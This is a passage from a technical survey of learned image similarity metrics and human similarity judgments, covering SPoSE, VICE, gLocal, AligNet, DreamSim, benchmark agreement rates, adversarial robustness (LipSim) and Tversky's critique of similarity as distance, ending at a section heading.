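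SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding) learns a list of numbers for each object directly from the triplet choices, without a network or pixels. Hebart and colleagues used it to fit 66 dimensions to the THINGS choices. Each of the 1,854 objects starts with random numbers, and training adjusts them to lower the softmax loss, with the dot product as the similarity. The numbers can't be negative, and a penalty on their size pushes most of them to exactly zero. An object therefore has some amount of a property or none of it, which helps to explain why many of the dimensions are easy to name. The final table has about 122,000 numbers, and 4.7 million choices are plenty to fit them.

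VICE (variational interpretable concept embeddings) adds uncertainty by learning an average and a variance for every object on every dimension. To predict a triplet, it draws 50 random versions of the whole table, applies the softmax rule to each and averages the results. This estimates how people's votes would divide on a triplet that only one person saw. Neither method is an image similarity metric in the usual sense. Both learn an object's numbers from people's choices about that object, so they have no numbers for a new photograph.

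### gLocal: fitting a backbone to THINGS without breaking it

In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues scored new photographs using a frozen pretrained backbone. They replaced each embedding $x$ with $Wx + b$, fitting the square matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ to the THINGS choices with the softmax loss. They argue that pretraining determines which images are close neighbours but barely constrains their large-scale arrangement. For example, a classifier has to separate tabby cats from raccoons, but nothing in its loss directly places tabbies nearer to other cats than to raccoons.

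The simplest version, called the naive transform, penalises only the size of the entries in $W$. It raised the agreement rate of a large CLIP model on held-out THINGS triplets from 46.7 to 60.1 percent, but it badly damaged the fine structure of the embedding. Only 12.2 percent of the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set kept the same nearest neighbour after the transform.

The damage occurs because the THINGS triplets never compare two photographs of the same object, such as two terriers. The dataset has one photograph per object, and the triplets are random, so a typical one might show a dog, a hammer and a lemon. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, one that separates animals from tools and one that separates dog breeds, and that $W$ multiplies them by $w_1$ and $w_2$. A large $w_1$, say 3, fits the choices well, while $w_2$ hardly affects the fit. The naive penalty,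 $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, is lowest when $w_2$ is zero, which erases the difference between breeds.

Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced this penalty with one that grows with the distance between $W$ and a matrix that stretches all directions equally. In the toy case, the penalty becomes $(w_1 - \bar{w})^2 + (w_2 - \bar{w})^2$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the two weights. With $w_1$ at 3, the penalty is 4.5 if $w_2$ is 0 and zero if $w_2$ is 3. Directions that the choices don't affect now stretch along with the others instead of disappearing. This "global" transform preserved the nearest neighbour of 73.7 percent of the photographs.

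The gLocal transform adds a second safeguard, which needs no human data. The softmax rule turns each ImageNet photograph's similarities to other photographs into probabilities, once before the transform and once after it, and a further loss term penalises differences between the two sets. The share of preserved neighbours rose to 76.3 percent, but most of the improvement had already come from the change of penalty.

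The table shows results for the large CLIP model trained on OpenAI's original data. In five-shot classification, a simple classifier learns each class from five labelled examples. Anomaly detection means spotting images that don't belong to a given class, and 50 is what random guessing would score.

| | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate on THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
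| Five-shot classification, average accuracy | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection, average score | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

Preserving the local structure barely reduced agreement with human judgments. A further analysis, which split each embedding into its ten directions of greatest variation and the remaining 758, suggests why. The gLocal embedding resembled the naive one in the ten main directions and the original in the others. Training on human choices seems to change mainly a few broad directions, while the differences between similar images depend on the rest.

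The gains were largest where broad categories matter. In one test, a classifier learned 13 broad classes from some of their members and was tested on others, and gLocal raised its accuracy from 65.3 to 71.9 percent. On the finest distinctions, such as textures, some CLIP models lost about a percentage point. The team also fitted transforms to deliberately wrong choices, and these transforms either left the embedding unchanged or made it much worse, so the improvement depends on the human answers. Networks trained only to classify ImageNet gained little outside the broad-category tests. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts that people use, which a linear transform can't supply.

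### AligNet: a model that stands in for people

Changing the backbone itself takes more varied triplets than THINGS contains. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) generated them with a "teacher" model that imitates people. To build the teacher, they fitted a linear transform to the embeddings of SigLIP-So400m, a caption-trained model similar to CLIP, with the global penalty described above. They used the probabilities from VICE as targets instead of single choices. The teacher's agreement rate on THINGS rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, and they estimated the ceiling at 66.7 percent.

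The researchers then used the adjusted teacher to embed ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs and sorted them into 500 clusters. Each triplet combines two photographs from one cluster with one from another. They drew 10 million triplets, after finding that using more did not further improve results on other vision tasks. The teacher labels each triplet with three probabilities, one for each possible answer, such as 70, 20 and 10 percent.

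Other backbones, the "students", learn from these labels. A student computes three probabilities for each triplet, and training lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these and the label's probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two sets match. If the student gives 40, 35 and 25 percent in the example, it is 0.19. AligNet adjusts all of a student's weights, whereas DreamSim adjusts under one percent. A second loss term penalises the squared distance between the student's weights and their pretrained values, to keep the student from losing what it learned in pretraining.

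Muttenthaler and colleagues also ran two comparisons. In one, they fitted only a linear transform to each student, using the THINGS data. In the other, they trained students on labels from the original SigLIP, which was not fitted to human choices. The table gives the agreement rates on THINGS.

| Student | Original | Linear fit to THINGS | Labels from unadjusted teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
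| DINO | 46.8% | 56.8% | 47.9% | 60.6% |
| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 60.5% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP (smaller) | 43.2% | 61.5% | 46.4% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet classifier | 34.9% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 60.5% |

Labels from the unadjusted teacher barely helped DINO and slightly hurt DINOv2, so the gains in these two models came from the human choices, not the teacher's captions. The linear fit achieved about 85 percent of AligNet's improvement for DINOv2 and 73 percent for DINO, but only 41 percent for the ImageNet classifier. Since a linear fit adds no information about an image, the self-supervised embeddings must already contain most of what the THINGS choices depend on. This supports the idea that these models weight attributes badly, at least for high-level similarity. On NIGHTS, the add-on network gave DINO only about a quarter of the improvement that LoRA did. This suggests that mid-level similarity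 requires deeper changes, but the two comparisons differ in too many ways to be sure.

The team collected a separate test dataset, Levels, with odd-one-out choices by 473 people on ImageNet photographs. Five people saw each triplet. When the three images came from different categories, a person matched the majority of the others 61.9 percent of the time. On these triplets, AligNet training raised DINOv2's agreement with the majority from 57.4 to 68.6 percent, and DINO's from 52.4 to 65.7 percent. As with NIGHTS, a model can exceed the human agreement rate.

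When all three images came from one category, DINO reached 62.9 percent before any training on human data, close to the 65.9 percent for people. AligNet left DINO's figure unchanged, while the linear fit and the unadjusted teacher's labels both lowered it. Within a category, then, the self-supervised model already matched people about as well as any of the human-aligned models did, and AligNet mainly corrected how DINO arranges whole categories.

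The team also timed people's answers. People tend to answer more slowly on triplets they disagree about, so a model that matches human judgments should be less certain about those triplets. For triplets from different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from near zero (at most 0.18) before training to between 0.4 and 0.5 afterward. Hinge training on unanimous labels has no comparable way to teach a model when to be uncertain.

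In the *Nature* version of their paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge cases in which an AligNet-trained model disagreed with a control trained without the human choices. Every participant sided with the AligNet model more often than with the control.

With one labelled example per class, AligNet also raised accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and it made DINOv2 2.7 times as accurate on a dataset of pet breeds. On photographs selected because they fool classifiers, it raised accuracy by 5.6 points on average. Results were mixed on blurred or noisy images and on drawings, and SigLIP became slightly worse at both.

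To distinguish the effect of the teacher's labels from that of pretraining, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a randomly initialized network on the 10 million triplets. It nearly matched the pretrained students on THINGS and on some tests of broad categories, but with one example per class it reached only 27 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56 percent for a SigLIP model of the same size. The triplets can teach a network to separate animals from tools, but most of the detail needed to tell ImageNet's 1,000 categories apart has to come from pretraining.

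### Choices about social scenes

The same methods work on video. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, collected 49,484 odd-one-out choices from 245 people on 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. They told participants to focus on what the people in the clips were doing. They held out 50 clips for testing and excluded triplets that mixed these with training clips, which left 24,096 triplets for training and 368 for testing.

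Garcia and Isik's loss has two parts. The first is a hinge loss with a margin of 0.2. To apply it to odd-one-out data, they treat one of the two similar clips as the reference and the odd clip as the candidate that should be further away. The second part is computed six times per pass through the data, each time on 24 clips, and it falls as the model's distances correlate more strongly with the human ones. The human similarity of two clips is how often people left them together when both appeared in a triplet. Garcia and Isik trained fewer than 2 percent of each model's parameters, using LoRA at rank 16, as in DreamSim.

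The measure of success was the squared rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human ones on the test clips. Two halves of the human data predicted each other with a score of 0.213, which serves as the ceiling. V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised model that learns from about a million hours of video by predicting missing parts, scored 0.086 before training on the human choices and 0.172 after. The best language model, which had only a one-sentence caption of each clip, scored 0.134. A smaller version of V-JEPA improved from 0.058 to 0.165 with the full loss, compared with 0.158 using the hinge part alone and 0.131 using the correlation part alone. Training on similarities between captions instead of human choices gave 0.123.

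From a fairly small set of human choices, a self-supervised video model can learn a kind of similarity that its original training largely missed, and captions don't fully explain what it learns. But the test used only 368 triplets to cover 637 pairs of clips, so people had on average fewer than two chances to judge each pair. This helps explain the low ceiling and makes the difference between 0.172 and 0.134 hard to measure precisely. The participants were also mostly students, with an average age of 19.5.

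### How many triplets it takes

Theory gives a rough guide to how much data a learned metric needs. In *Metric Learning in an RKHS*, Tatli, Chen and colleagues (2025) study metrics that apply a linear transform to fixed features and then measure distance, much like the naive transform above. They prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{C\,\lambda}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of triplets, $\lambda$ is a limit on the size of the transform, and $C$ depends on the features, the loss and the required confidence. The excess loss is how much worse the fitted metric does on new triplets than the best metric within the limit. Halving it takes four times as many triplets.

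If the embedding has $d$ numbers and the metric can use every direction, $\lambda$ has to grow in proportion to $d$, so the number of triplets needed grows with $d^2$. This is also the number of entries in a $d$ by $d$ matrix. For an embedding of 768 numbers, $d^2$ is about 590,000, and for the AligNet teacher's 1,152 numbers it is 1.3 million. The 4.7 million THINGS choices exceed both. The NIGHTS training set is far smaller than either, and by the same count it could determine a metric with only about 126 free directions. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

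In practice, the number of directions that matter is often much smaller than $d$. Tatli and colleagues show that the number of triplets needed depends on this effective dimension, and that a tighter limit on the transform reduces that number but may exclude the metric that best fits human judgments. The penalties in gLocal and AligNet and the low rank of DreamSim's corrections are similar constraints, but they restrict how the model can depart from its pretrained state, whereas the theorem's limit is on the size of the transform. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them directly, least of all to DreamSim and AligNet, which change the features themselves.

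The theorem also assumes that every triplet uses newly drawn images. NIGHTS comes close to this, with about 60,000 images for 20,019 triplets. The THINGS choices all concern the same 1,854 photographs, so beyond some point more choices improve the similarity estimates for those photographs but provide little information about others.

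## How often models agree with people

The most direct test of a metric is to count how often its choice matches the human one. Fu and colleagues did this on the NIGHTS test triplets, which they had kept out of training. The table gives the agreement rates; guessing would score 50 percent. In the backbone names, B stands for the "base" size of about 86 million weights, and the number after it is the patch width in pixels.

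| Metric | What it learned from | Agreement on NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | nothing (a fixed formula) | 57.3% |
| LPIPS | object labels, then BAPPS votes | 70.7% |
| MAE B/16 | images alone | 82.1% |
| CLIP B/32 | captions | 83.1% |
| DISTS, an older metric for structure and texture | object labels, then human judgments of damaged images | 86.0% |
| OpenCLIP B/32 | captions | 87.6% |
| DINO B/16 | images alone | 90.1% |
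| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined | no human judgments | 90.8% |
| The same, with a small added network | NIGHTS | 93.4% |
| The same, tuned with LoRA (DreamSim) | NIGHTS | 96.2% |

With about 1,800 test triplets, a score near 90 percent has a margin of error of roughly 1.4 points, so MAE and CLIP are effectively tied, as are DINO and the untuned combination.

The two self-supervised models, DINO and MAE, are eight points apart, a larger gap than between DINO and OpenCLIP, so self-supervised training does not produce one particular kind of similarity. MAE did best on colour in the comparison by Igali and Shamoi but has the lowest score of the four backbones here.

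Larger networks did not reliably score higher. The large versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP scored 81.8 and 85.9 percent, slightly below the base versions in the table. A DINO with a quarter as many weights reached 89.6 percent. Only MAE improved steadily with size, and its largest version reached just 83.5 percent.

### What human data adds, and what combining models adds

Unlike plain DINO, DreamSim combines three backbones and learns from human choices. Combining the backbones without tuning raises the score from 90.1 to 90.8 percent, and tuning the combination on human choices raises it to 96.2. If tuning comes first, the best single backbone, OpenCLIP, reaches 95.5 percent, and combining then adds 0.7 points. In either order, human data accounts for about 5.4 of the 6.1 points gained.

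The combined model's 0.7-point lead over the single tuned OpenCLIP is uncertain. Fu and colleagues trained the combined model five times from different random starts and got between 95.1 and 96.3 percent, with an average of 95.9. The tuned OpenCLIP's score falls inside that range. LoRA's advantage over the small added network is real, since the five runs with that network averaged 93.3 percent and never passed 93.9.

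The combined embedding is also longer, with 1,792 numbers, but its length does not explain the score. When the team kept only the 512 directions along which the embeddings vary most, it still agreed with people 95.7 percent of the time.

The benefit of tuning differed between backbones. The last column below shows what share of a model's disagreements with people disappeared.

| Backbone | Untuned | Tuned with LoRA | Disagreements removed |
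|---|---|---|---|
| MAE B/16 | 82.1% | 90.5% | 47% |
| CLIP B/32 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 64% |
| OpenCLIP B/32 | 87.6% | 95.5% | 64% |
| DINO B/16 | 90.1% | 94.6% | 45% |

Tuning removed nearly two thirds of the caption-trained models' disagreements with people, but less than half of the self-supervised models'. DINO led before tuning and OpenCLIP after it, although the final gap between them is within the margin of error. The difference is clearer for CLIP and MAE, which started a point apart and ended 3.4 points apart. Perhaps caption-trained embeddings contain much of what people respond to in NIGHTS but weight it badly, while MAE's lack some of it or encode it in a form that LoRA can't easily use. But the comparison covers only four models with one training run each, and they differ in patch size and training data as well as in objective.

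### Newer models on the same test

Wang and colleagues also measured 96.2 percent for DreamSim in their July 2026 comparison. They added Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a model with 8 billion weights that turns images and text into a single vector. Untuned, it scored 87.9 percent, below the 90.1 percent for DINO, which is about a hundredth of its size. After the team trained it on human judgments they had collected about other generated images, it reached 94.0 percent. That training halved the model's disagreements with people on the NIGHTS triplets without including any of them, so what it learned carried over to a different image generator and a different question format.

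Vision-language models' scores on NIGHTS should be read with some care. Wang and colleagues note that developers have trained some of these models on similarity benchmarks such as NIGHTS. They instead tested two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on their own triplets.

LPIPS scored 76.4 percent in this comparison, against 70.7 in the original. The 5.7-point gap is too large for chance, and Wang and colleagues do not explain it. Both scores probably come from the same version of LPIPS. The 70.7 belongs to the version built on AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the 2026 comparison lists LPIPS at 62 million weights, which is about the size of AlexNet and less than half that of VGG, the usual alternative. A difference in image size is a likelier cause. LPIPS compares small regions, so shrinking NIGHTS images from 768 pixels wide to 224 makes each region cover more than three times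 as much of the scene in each direction. That could easily change which candidate comes out closer.

A third measurement, in *DiffSim* (Song, Liu and Shou, 2024), agrees with the lower figure. The paper reports 71.1 percent for LPIPS and 82.3 for CLIP, within half a point of the original scores for LPIPS and for the CLIP version with 16-pixel patches, so its 85.2 percent for DINOv2 can reasonably be compared with the 90.1 for the older DINO. On THINGS the order is reversed, with DINOv2 about four points ahead before any tuning. A newer self-supervised model can evidently agree with people more than an older one does on one kind of similarity and less on another.

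DiffSim takes its features from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. It adds noise to both images, runs them through the generator's network, and uses the network's attention mechanism to match regions of one image to similar regions of the other before comparing them. It scored 86.5 percent on NIGHTS without training on human judgments. Without the matching step, it scored 66.8 percent, so comparing the same positions in two images works badly when objects are in different places.

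Song and colleagues searched over layers and noise levels for each benchmark and reported the best result, which makes 86.5 percent somewhat optimistic. The test may also favour their method, because the NIGHTS images were made with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is nearly the same generator their method uses. A version built on the newer Stable Diffusion XL scored only 78.1 percent. But that version also did worse on six other benchmarks, so the shared generator is not clearly the reason for the gap.

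### What counts as a good score

An agreement rate means little without knowing how often people agree with each other. Wang and colleagues measure this as human consensus, the chance that two answers drawn at random from the votes on a triplet are the same. If $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are the shares of voters who picked each image, then

$$\text{consensus} = y_1^2 + y_2^2 + y_3^2$$

If 80 percent of people choose one of two options and 20 percent choose the other, the consensus $\sum_i y_i^2$, where $y_i$ is the share choosing option $i$, is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. This is how often a typical voter would agree with another. A model that always gives the popular answer would match 80 percent of voters, so it would agree with people more often than the typical voter does. The same happens whenever people disagree and one answer is more popular than the rest. Each $y_i^2$ is at most $y_i$ times the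 largest share, and the shares add up to 1, so the sum can't exceed the largest share. A model that matches the consensus is therefore about as good as another person, while the highest possible score for a model that gives everyone the same answer is the average of the largest shares.

Consensus on the odd-one-out test set of Wang and colleagues is 67.5 percent, averaged over all their questions, most of which name an aspect such as colour. Their best model that scores pairs of images reached 64.7 percent, which looks like a shortfall of 2.8 points. But the formula is generous when there are few votes, because the two random answers may come from the same voter, in which case they always match. With about 4.7 votes per question this happens 21 percent of the time. Taking those cases out gives

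$$\frac{0.675 - 0.212}{1 - 0.212} \approx 0.59$$

The model's score doesn't have this bias, so the fine-tuned model probably predicts a person's answer about 6 points better than another person would.

The formula isn't useful on NIGHTS because every remaining triplet has unanimous votes, so consensus is 100 percent by construction. The last voting round gives a better estimate, that a new person would match the labels a little more than 90 percent of the time.

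A made-up example shows how much the filter can change a score. Suppose half the triplets in a 2AFC set split people 95 to 5 and the other half 60 to 40. A model that always gives the popular answer matches 95 percent of voters on the first half and 60 percent on the second, or 77.5 percent overall. If the filter keeps only triplets on which all seven voters agree, about 70 percent of the first half remain but only 3 percent of the second, and the same model scores 99.8 percent.

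This is why 96 percent on NIGHTS and 60 percent on an unfiltered odd-one-out set may be equally good. Both are at or above the rate at which one person predicts another. Untuned DINO also predicts the NIGHTS labels about as well as one more person would, though it may be wrong on different triplets. The 60 percent looks less impressive compared with the highest possible score. No model can exceed about 67 percent on THINGS, so 60 percent covers 79 percent of the distance from guessing to that maximum.

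Filtering by voter agreement doesn't seem to change how the models rank. Wang and colleagues scored their models on subsets in which larger and larger shares of voters chose the most popular answer. All the scores rose, and the order of the models stayed the same.

### What NIGHTS training does to the other datasets

Fu and colleagues also tested their tuned models on BAPPS and THINGS. Tuning raised agreement with people on BAPPS, which uses distorted image patches, for nearly every model. The tuned versions of DINO, OpenCLIP and the combination did about as well as LPIPS, which was trained on BAPPS judgments. Wang and colleagues measured 68.3 percent agreement for DreamSim and 68.4 percent for LPIPS. Two people agree about 67 percent of the time, so BAPPS has little room left to separate the two metrics.

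TID2013 and KADID-10k are collections of damaged photographs with averaged human quality ratings. On TID2013, the rank correlation between metric scores and human ratings rose from 0.757 for the untuned combination to 0.814 for DreamSim. On KADID-10k, it rose from 0.812 to 0.868. LPIPS was still a little ahead on both, at 0.838 and 0.883.

MAE was the exception on BAPPS, where it had the best score of the untuned backbones and tuning lowered that score. MAE learns by filling in missing pixels, which probably makes it sensitive to blur and noise. Tuning on NIGHTS, where these distortions matter little, may have made it rely more on pose and layout.

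On THINGS, tuning lowered agreement. Fu and colleagues take the two results as a sign that people making an automatic judgment attend to visible differences rather than to an object's category. This inference is weak because the THINGS answers also come from people, who grouped objects largely by kind. Treating only NIGHTS as a record of automatic judgment assumes the conclusion.

A simpler explanation is the difference between the image sets. All three pictures in a NIGHTS triplet show the same category, so people can't use category to choose an answer, and training doesn't reward a model for keeping categories apart. In THINGS the three pictures show different objects, and a large share of the answers depend on category. The naive transform fitted to THINGS had the opposite problem and erased differences between images of the same object. On this account, people have no general preference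 for appearance or category, and use whichever one separates the images in front of them.

The question format also differs, since only NIGHTS has a fixed reference image. Testing the claim about automatic judgment would require showing the same people triplets in which category and appearance conflict, briefly in one condition and without a time limit in the other.

### The 2022 study of THINGS

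In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) studied which properties of a model bring it closer to people's judgments on THINGS. They used an early batch of 1.46 million odd-one-out choices from 5,301 workers. The ceiling on agreement, estimated from 1,000 triplets with 25 answers each, was 67.22 percent, plus or minus about one percentage point.

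A model's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs was almost uncorrelated with its agreement with people (0.099 across all models). To find what affected agreement, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared groups of networks that differed in only one respect. Agreement rates differed clearly between training objectives when the architecture was the same, but were similar across architectures trained with the same objective, even though their ImageNet accuracies varied a lot. The number of weights had no visible effect.

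Two older self-supervised models did much worse than the rest. One learns to put shuffled pieces of an image back in order, and the other learns to tell how far an image has been rotated. The others all match two distorted views of the same image, as DINO does. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 also push the embeddings of different images apart. They agreed with people more often than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, which do not do this directly, although their ImageNet accuracies were lower. So comparing different images during training seems to improve agreement with people, even without human judgments of how different the images are.

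Models trained on captions, or on billions of labelled photographs, generally agreed with people more than models trained on ImageNet did. The caption-trained models had seen between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, but after a linear transform fitted to THINGS choices they all scored between 60 and 61.5 percent. Even those trained on the most images stayed below VICE, which was fitted directly to the choices and scored about 64 percent. Models trained on EcoSet, a dataset whose makers chose its categories to suit human perception, agreed with people less than ImageNet models did.

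Muttenthaler and colleagues checked these findings on two other datasets, in which 20 people had arranged photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. The training objective and training data again affected agreement, while model size and architecture did not. The linear transform fitted to THINGS also raised agreement on both datasets, so it had captured patterns that were not specific to one group of online workers.

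Average agreement conceals large differences between kinds of object. The team sorted the triplets by the VICE dimension that best explained the human choice, keeping only triplets that VICE predicted correctly. Models did well on food and animals and badly on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. The ranking of the models also changed from one dimension to another. Before the linear transform, some ImageNet classifiers were the best models on vehicles, and the caption-trained models were among the worst.

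The study tested only linear transforms, and most of its models were pretrained, with training recipes that differed in many ways at once. Its authors acknowledged both limits and suspected that closing the remaining gap would require human supervision while the representation is being learned. AligNet later added that supervision, and its best models reached about 62 percent on THINGS, only a point or so above the linear transforms.

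Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) explain part of the pattern in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They ran 22,248 THINGS photographs through 162 models and broke each model's image similarities into 50 dimensions, each measuring how strongly every image has some property. They then scored each dimension by how consistently it recurred in the other models. The more common half of a model's dimensions predicted 42 percent of human odd-one-out choices and the rarer half predicted 37 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Models whose dimensions were more common also tended to agree with people more, with a correlation of 0.76.

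Human raters found the dimensions most common across models easy to interpret, and about 80 percent of those dimensions grouped images at least partly by object or meaning. The raters could not make sense of 78 percent of the rarest dimensions, yet the rare dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarities as the common ones. That fits the view that existing embeddings weight their contents badly, since about half of what determines a distance is specific to the model and mostly irrelevant to people. Mahner and colleagues also compared nine models before and after AligNet-style training on human judgments, and found that the dimensions became more common across models in eight of them.

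Model size again made no difference, and neither did architecture. Training data mattered little, which seems to conflict with the 2022 result, but the two studies measured different things, and some comparisons in the later one included few models. For example, among ten self-supervised networks, those that match views of an image scored higher on average than those that solve puzzles, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction.

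### Fooling a metric on purpose

Agreement tests use ordinary images, but an attacker can look for a change that people can't see but that moves an image's embedding far from the original. The usual method calculates how a tiny change in each pixel value would affect the distance between the original and changed embeddings, shifts every pixel in the direction that increases that distance, trims the total change to a fixed limit, and repeats.

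*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) used engineered noise to attack DINO, CLIP, OpenCLIP and DreamSim, and found all of them vulnerable. One attack flips the metric's choice between two candidates, and the other increases the distance between an image and its own altered copy. For DreamSim, the copy could end up as far from the original as a picture of something else, although the two looked identical to a person. Someone could use this to get a copied picture past a filter. Training on NIGHTS does not prevent this, because none of its triplets contains an image with this kind of noise. A high agreement rate therefore describes how a metric behaves on images like those in the test, and the metric can behave quite differently on nearly identical images.

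Some earlier defences trained LPIPS on attacked images or averaged it over random changes to the input. These help against known attacks but guarantee nothing about new ones. Ghazanfari and colleagues wanted a guarantee, so they limited how fast the embedding can change. A network $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if changing its input by $\delta$ never moves its output by more than the length of $\delta$:

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le \|\delta\|$$

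If every embedding also has length 1, the cosine distance is one minus a dot product, so changing one image by $\delta$ can change the distance by at most $\|\delta\|$.

A choice between two candidates allows a sharper bound. Let $a$ be the candidate that the metric finds closer to the reference $x$, and $b$ the other one. The metric's margin is

$$M = d(x,b) - d(x,a) = f(x)\cdot\bigl(f(a)-f(b)\bigr)$$

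An altered reference changes $M$ by at most $\|\delta\|\,\|f(a)-f(b)\|$. The choice therefore can't flip as long as $\|\delta\|$ stays below

$$R = \frac{M}{\|f(a)-f(b)\|}$$

which is the certified radius. If the two distances are 0.30 and 0.20 and the candidates' embeddings lie 0.5 apart, the radius is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The guarantee covers changes to the reference image only, not to the candidates.

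The formula also limits the certified radius to at most 1, because $f(x)$ has length 1 and $M$ is therefore never larger than $\|f(a)-f(b)\|$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a 224 by 224 colour image uniformly by 1/255 is already a change of length 1.5. The guarantee thus covers only changes smaller than a uniform shift that nobody would notice. The metric may well resist larger changes, but the theorem does not cover them.

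LipSim builds such a network from layers that are each 1-Lipschitz. It first learns to copy DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet photographs, then trains on NIGHTS with a hinge loss. Its robustness comes with somewhat lower agreement with people. On clean NIGHTS images, LipSim scores 85.6 percent, below untuned DINO and more than ten points below DreamSim. Under two attacks, it scores 80.0 and 75.3 percent.

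## When people are told which aspect to compare

Scoring a metric by its agreement rate assumes that each pair of images has one correct degree of similarity, which some psychologists and philosophers doubt. Two photographs may match in colour and differ in pose, so how similar they are depends on what the viewer compares. On this view, a metric like DreamSim has learned one way of weighing colour against pose, and other people, or the same people asked a different question, may weigh them differently.

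### Why similarity may not be a distance

*Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) found that people's similarity judgments often depend on the direction of the comparison, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to Red China rather than the reverse. Two groups of 77 students rated the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, and they gave higher similarity ratings when the more prominent country came second.

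The effect also appeared with shapes. In one experiment, 32 people saw two block letters in quick succession, one of which was the standard, and said whether the letters were the same. They mistook the other letter for the standard 17.1 percent of the time when it was part of the standard, as F is part of E, and 12.4 percent of the time when the standard was part of the other letter.

Tversky explained this with a formula based on features instead of distances. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features of objects $a$ and $b$, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

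$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A)$$

where $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term covers the features both objects have, the second those only $a$ has, and the third those only $b$ has. People asked how similar $a$ is to $b$ focus on $a$, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. Take strokes as features, with $\theta$ = 1, $\alpha$ = 0.7 and $\beta$ = 0.3. E has four strokes and F has three of them. The similarity of F to E is then 3 − 0.3 = 2.7, while that of E to F is 3 − 0.7 = 2.3.

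Cosine distance can't reproduce this, but the error shows up in triplets only if images take turns as the reference. For example, people might judge image 2 closer than image 3 to image 1, image 3 closer than image 1 to image 2, and image 1 closer than image 2 to image 3. A symmetric distance would need $d_{12} < d_{13}$, $d_{23} < d_{12}$ and $d_{13} < d_{23}$, which is impossible. NIGHTS uses nearly every image in a single triplet with a fixed reference, so it can't show whether people judge such images asymmetrically. Tversky himself considered symmetry a useful approximation in many settings.

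Tversky's evidence that similarity depends on context is weaker than it first looks. Students chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49 percent chose Sweden and 36 percent Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 percent chose Sweden and 60 percent chose Hungary. Tversky concluded that the third country changes which features matter. But some of the 26 percent who chose Norway might otherwise have chosen Sweden. The two Nordic countries together had 40 percent, 9 points below Sweden's original share. With 35 students in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

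In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) repeated this experiment and a similar one with drawn faces, using larger samples and a preregistered plan. The average effect was 4.75 percent. When they asked people to rank the options, which prevents similar options from splitting the vote, the effect disappeared.

Context can still affect similarity judgments in other ways. *Similarity in context* (Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, 1997) found cycles in which people judged a target more similar to A than to B, to B than to C, and to C than to A. No fixed set of distances from the target can produce such a cycle, even if the distances are asymmetric.

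The most general objection comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, and Medin, Goldstone and Gentner discuss it in *Respects for Similarity* (1993). Goodman argued that any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others, so calling them similar means little until we specify in what respect. If Mary says that John is like Bill, her listener doesn't know what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players. Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is flexible, but argue that comparing two things largely determines which properties count. They compare this to aunts looking at a newborn, each of whom sees the features of a different ancestor.

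### Distances with adjustable weights

A distance can accommodate part of the objection if the weights of its dimensions may change. Born and colleagues credit the psychologist Robert Nosofsky with showing in 1986 that such distances fit human judgments very well. In a common form, the distance between images $x$ and $y$ in context $c$ is

$$d(x,y \mid c) = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k(c)\,(x_k - y_k)^2}$$

where $w_k(c)$ is the weight of dimension $k$ in that context. Suppose, in the earlier example of the cars, that the red car facing right and the blue car facing left each differ from the reference, a red car facing left, by 1 on one dimension. With equal weights they tie. If colour has a weight of 0.8 and direction 0.2, the distances are 0.45 for the red car and 0.89 for the blue one, and reversing the weights reverses the choice. The formula can therefore give different answers to different questions,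 but for any one set of weights the distance is still symmetric.

*Jointly Learning Multiple Measures of Similarities from Triplet Comparisons* (Zhang, Maji and Tomioka, 2015) notes that one bird may resemble a second in its head and a third in its back. For an early dataset of this kind, Zhang and colleagues collected about 100,000 triplets on whole birds and between 4,000 and 7,000 on each of five cropped views, such as the beak or the wing. They learned one shared embedding with a separate set of weights for each view. When triplets were scarce, this method predicted people's choices better than learning each view separately, because the views are related. However, it works only for a fixed list of views, and each new view needs its own triplets.

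### TPIPS: similarity in a named respect

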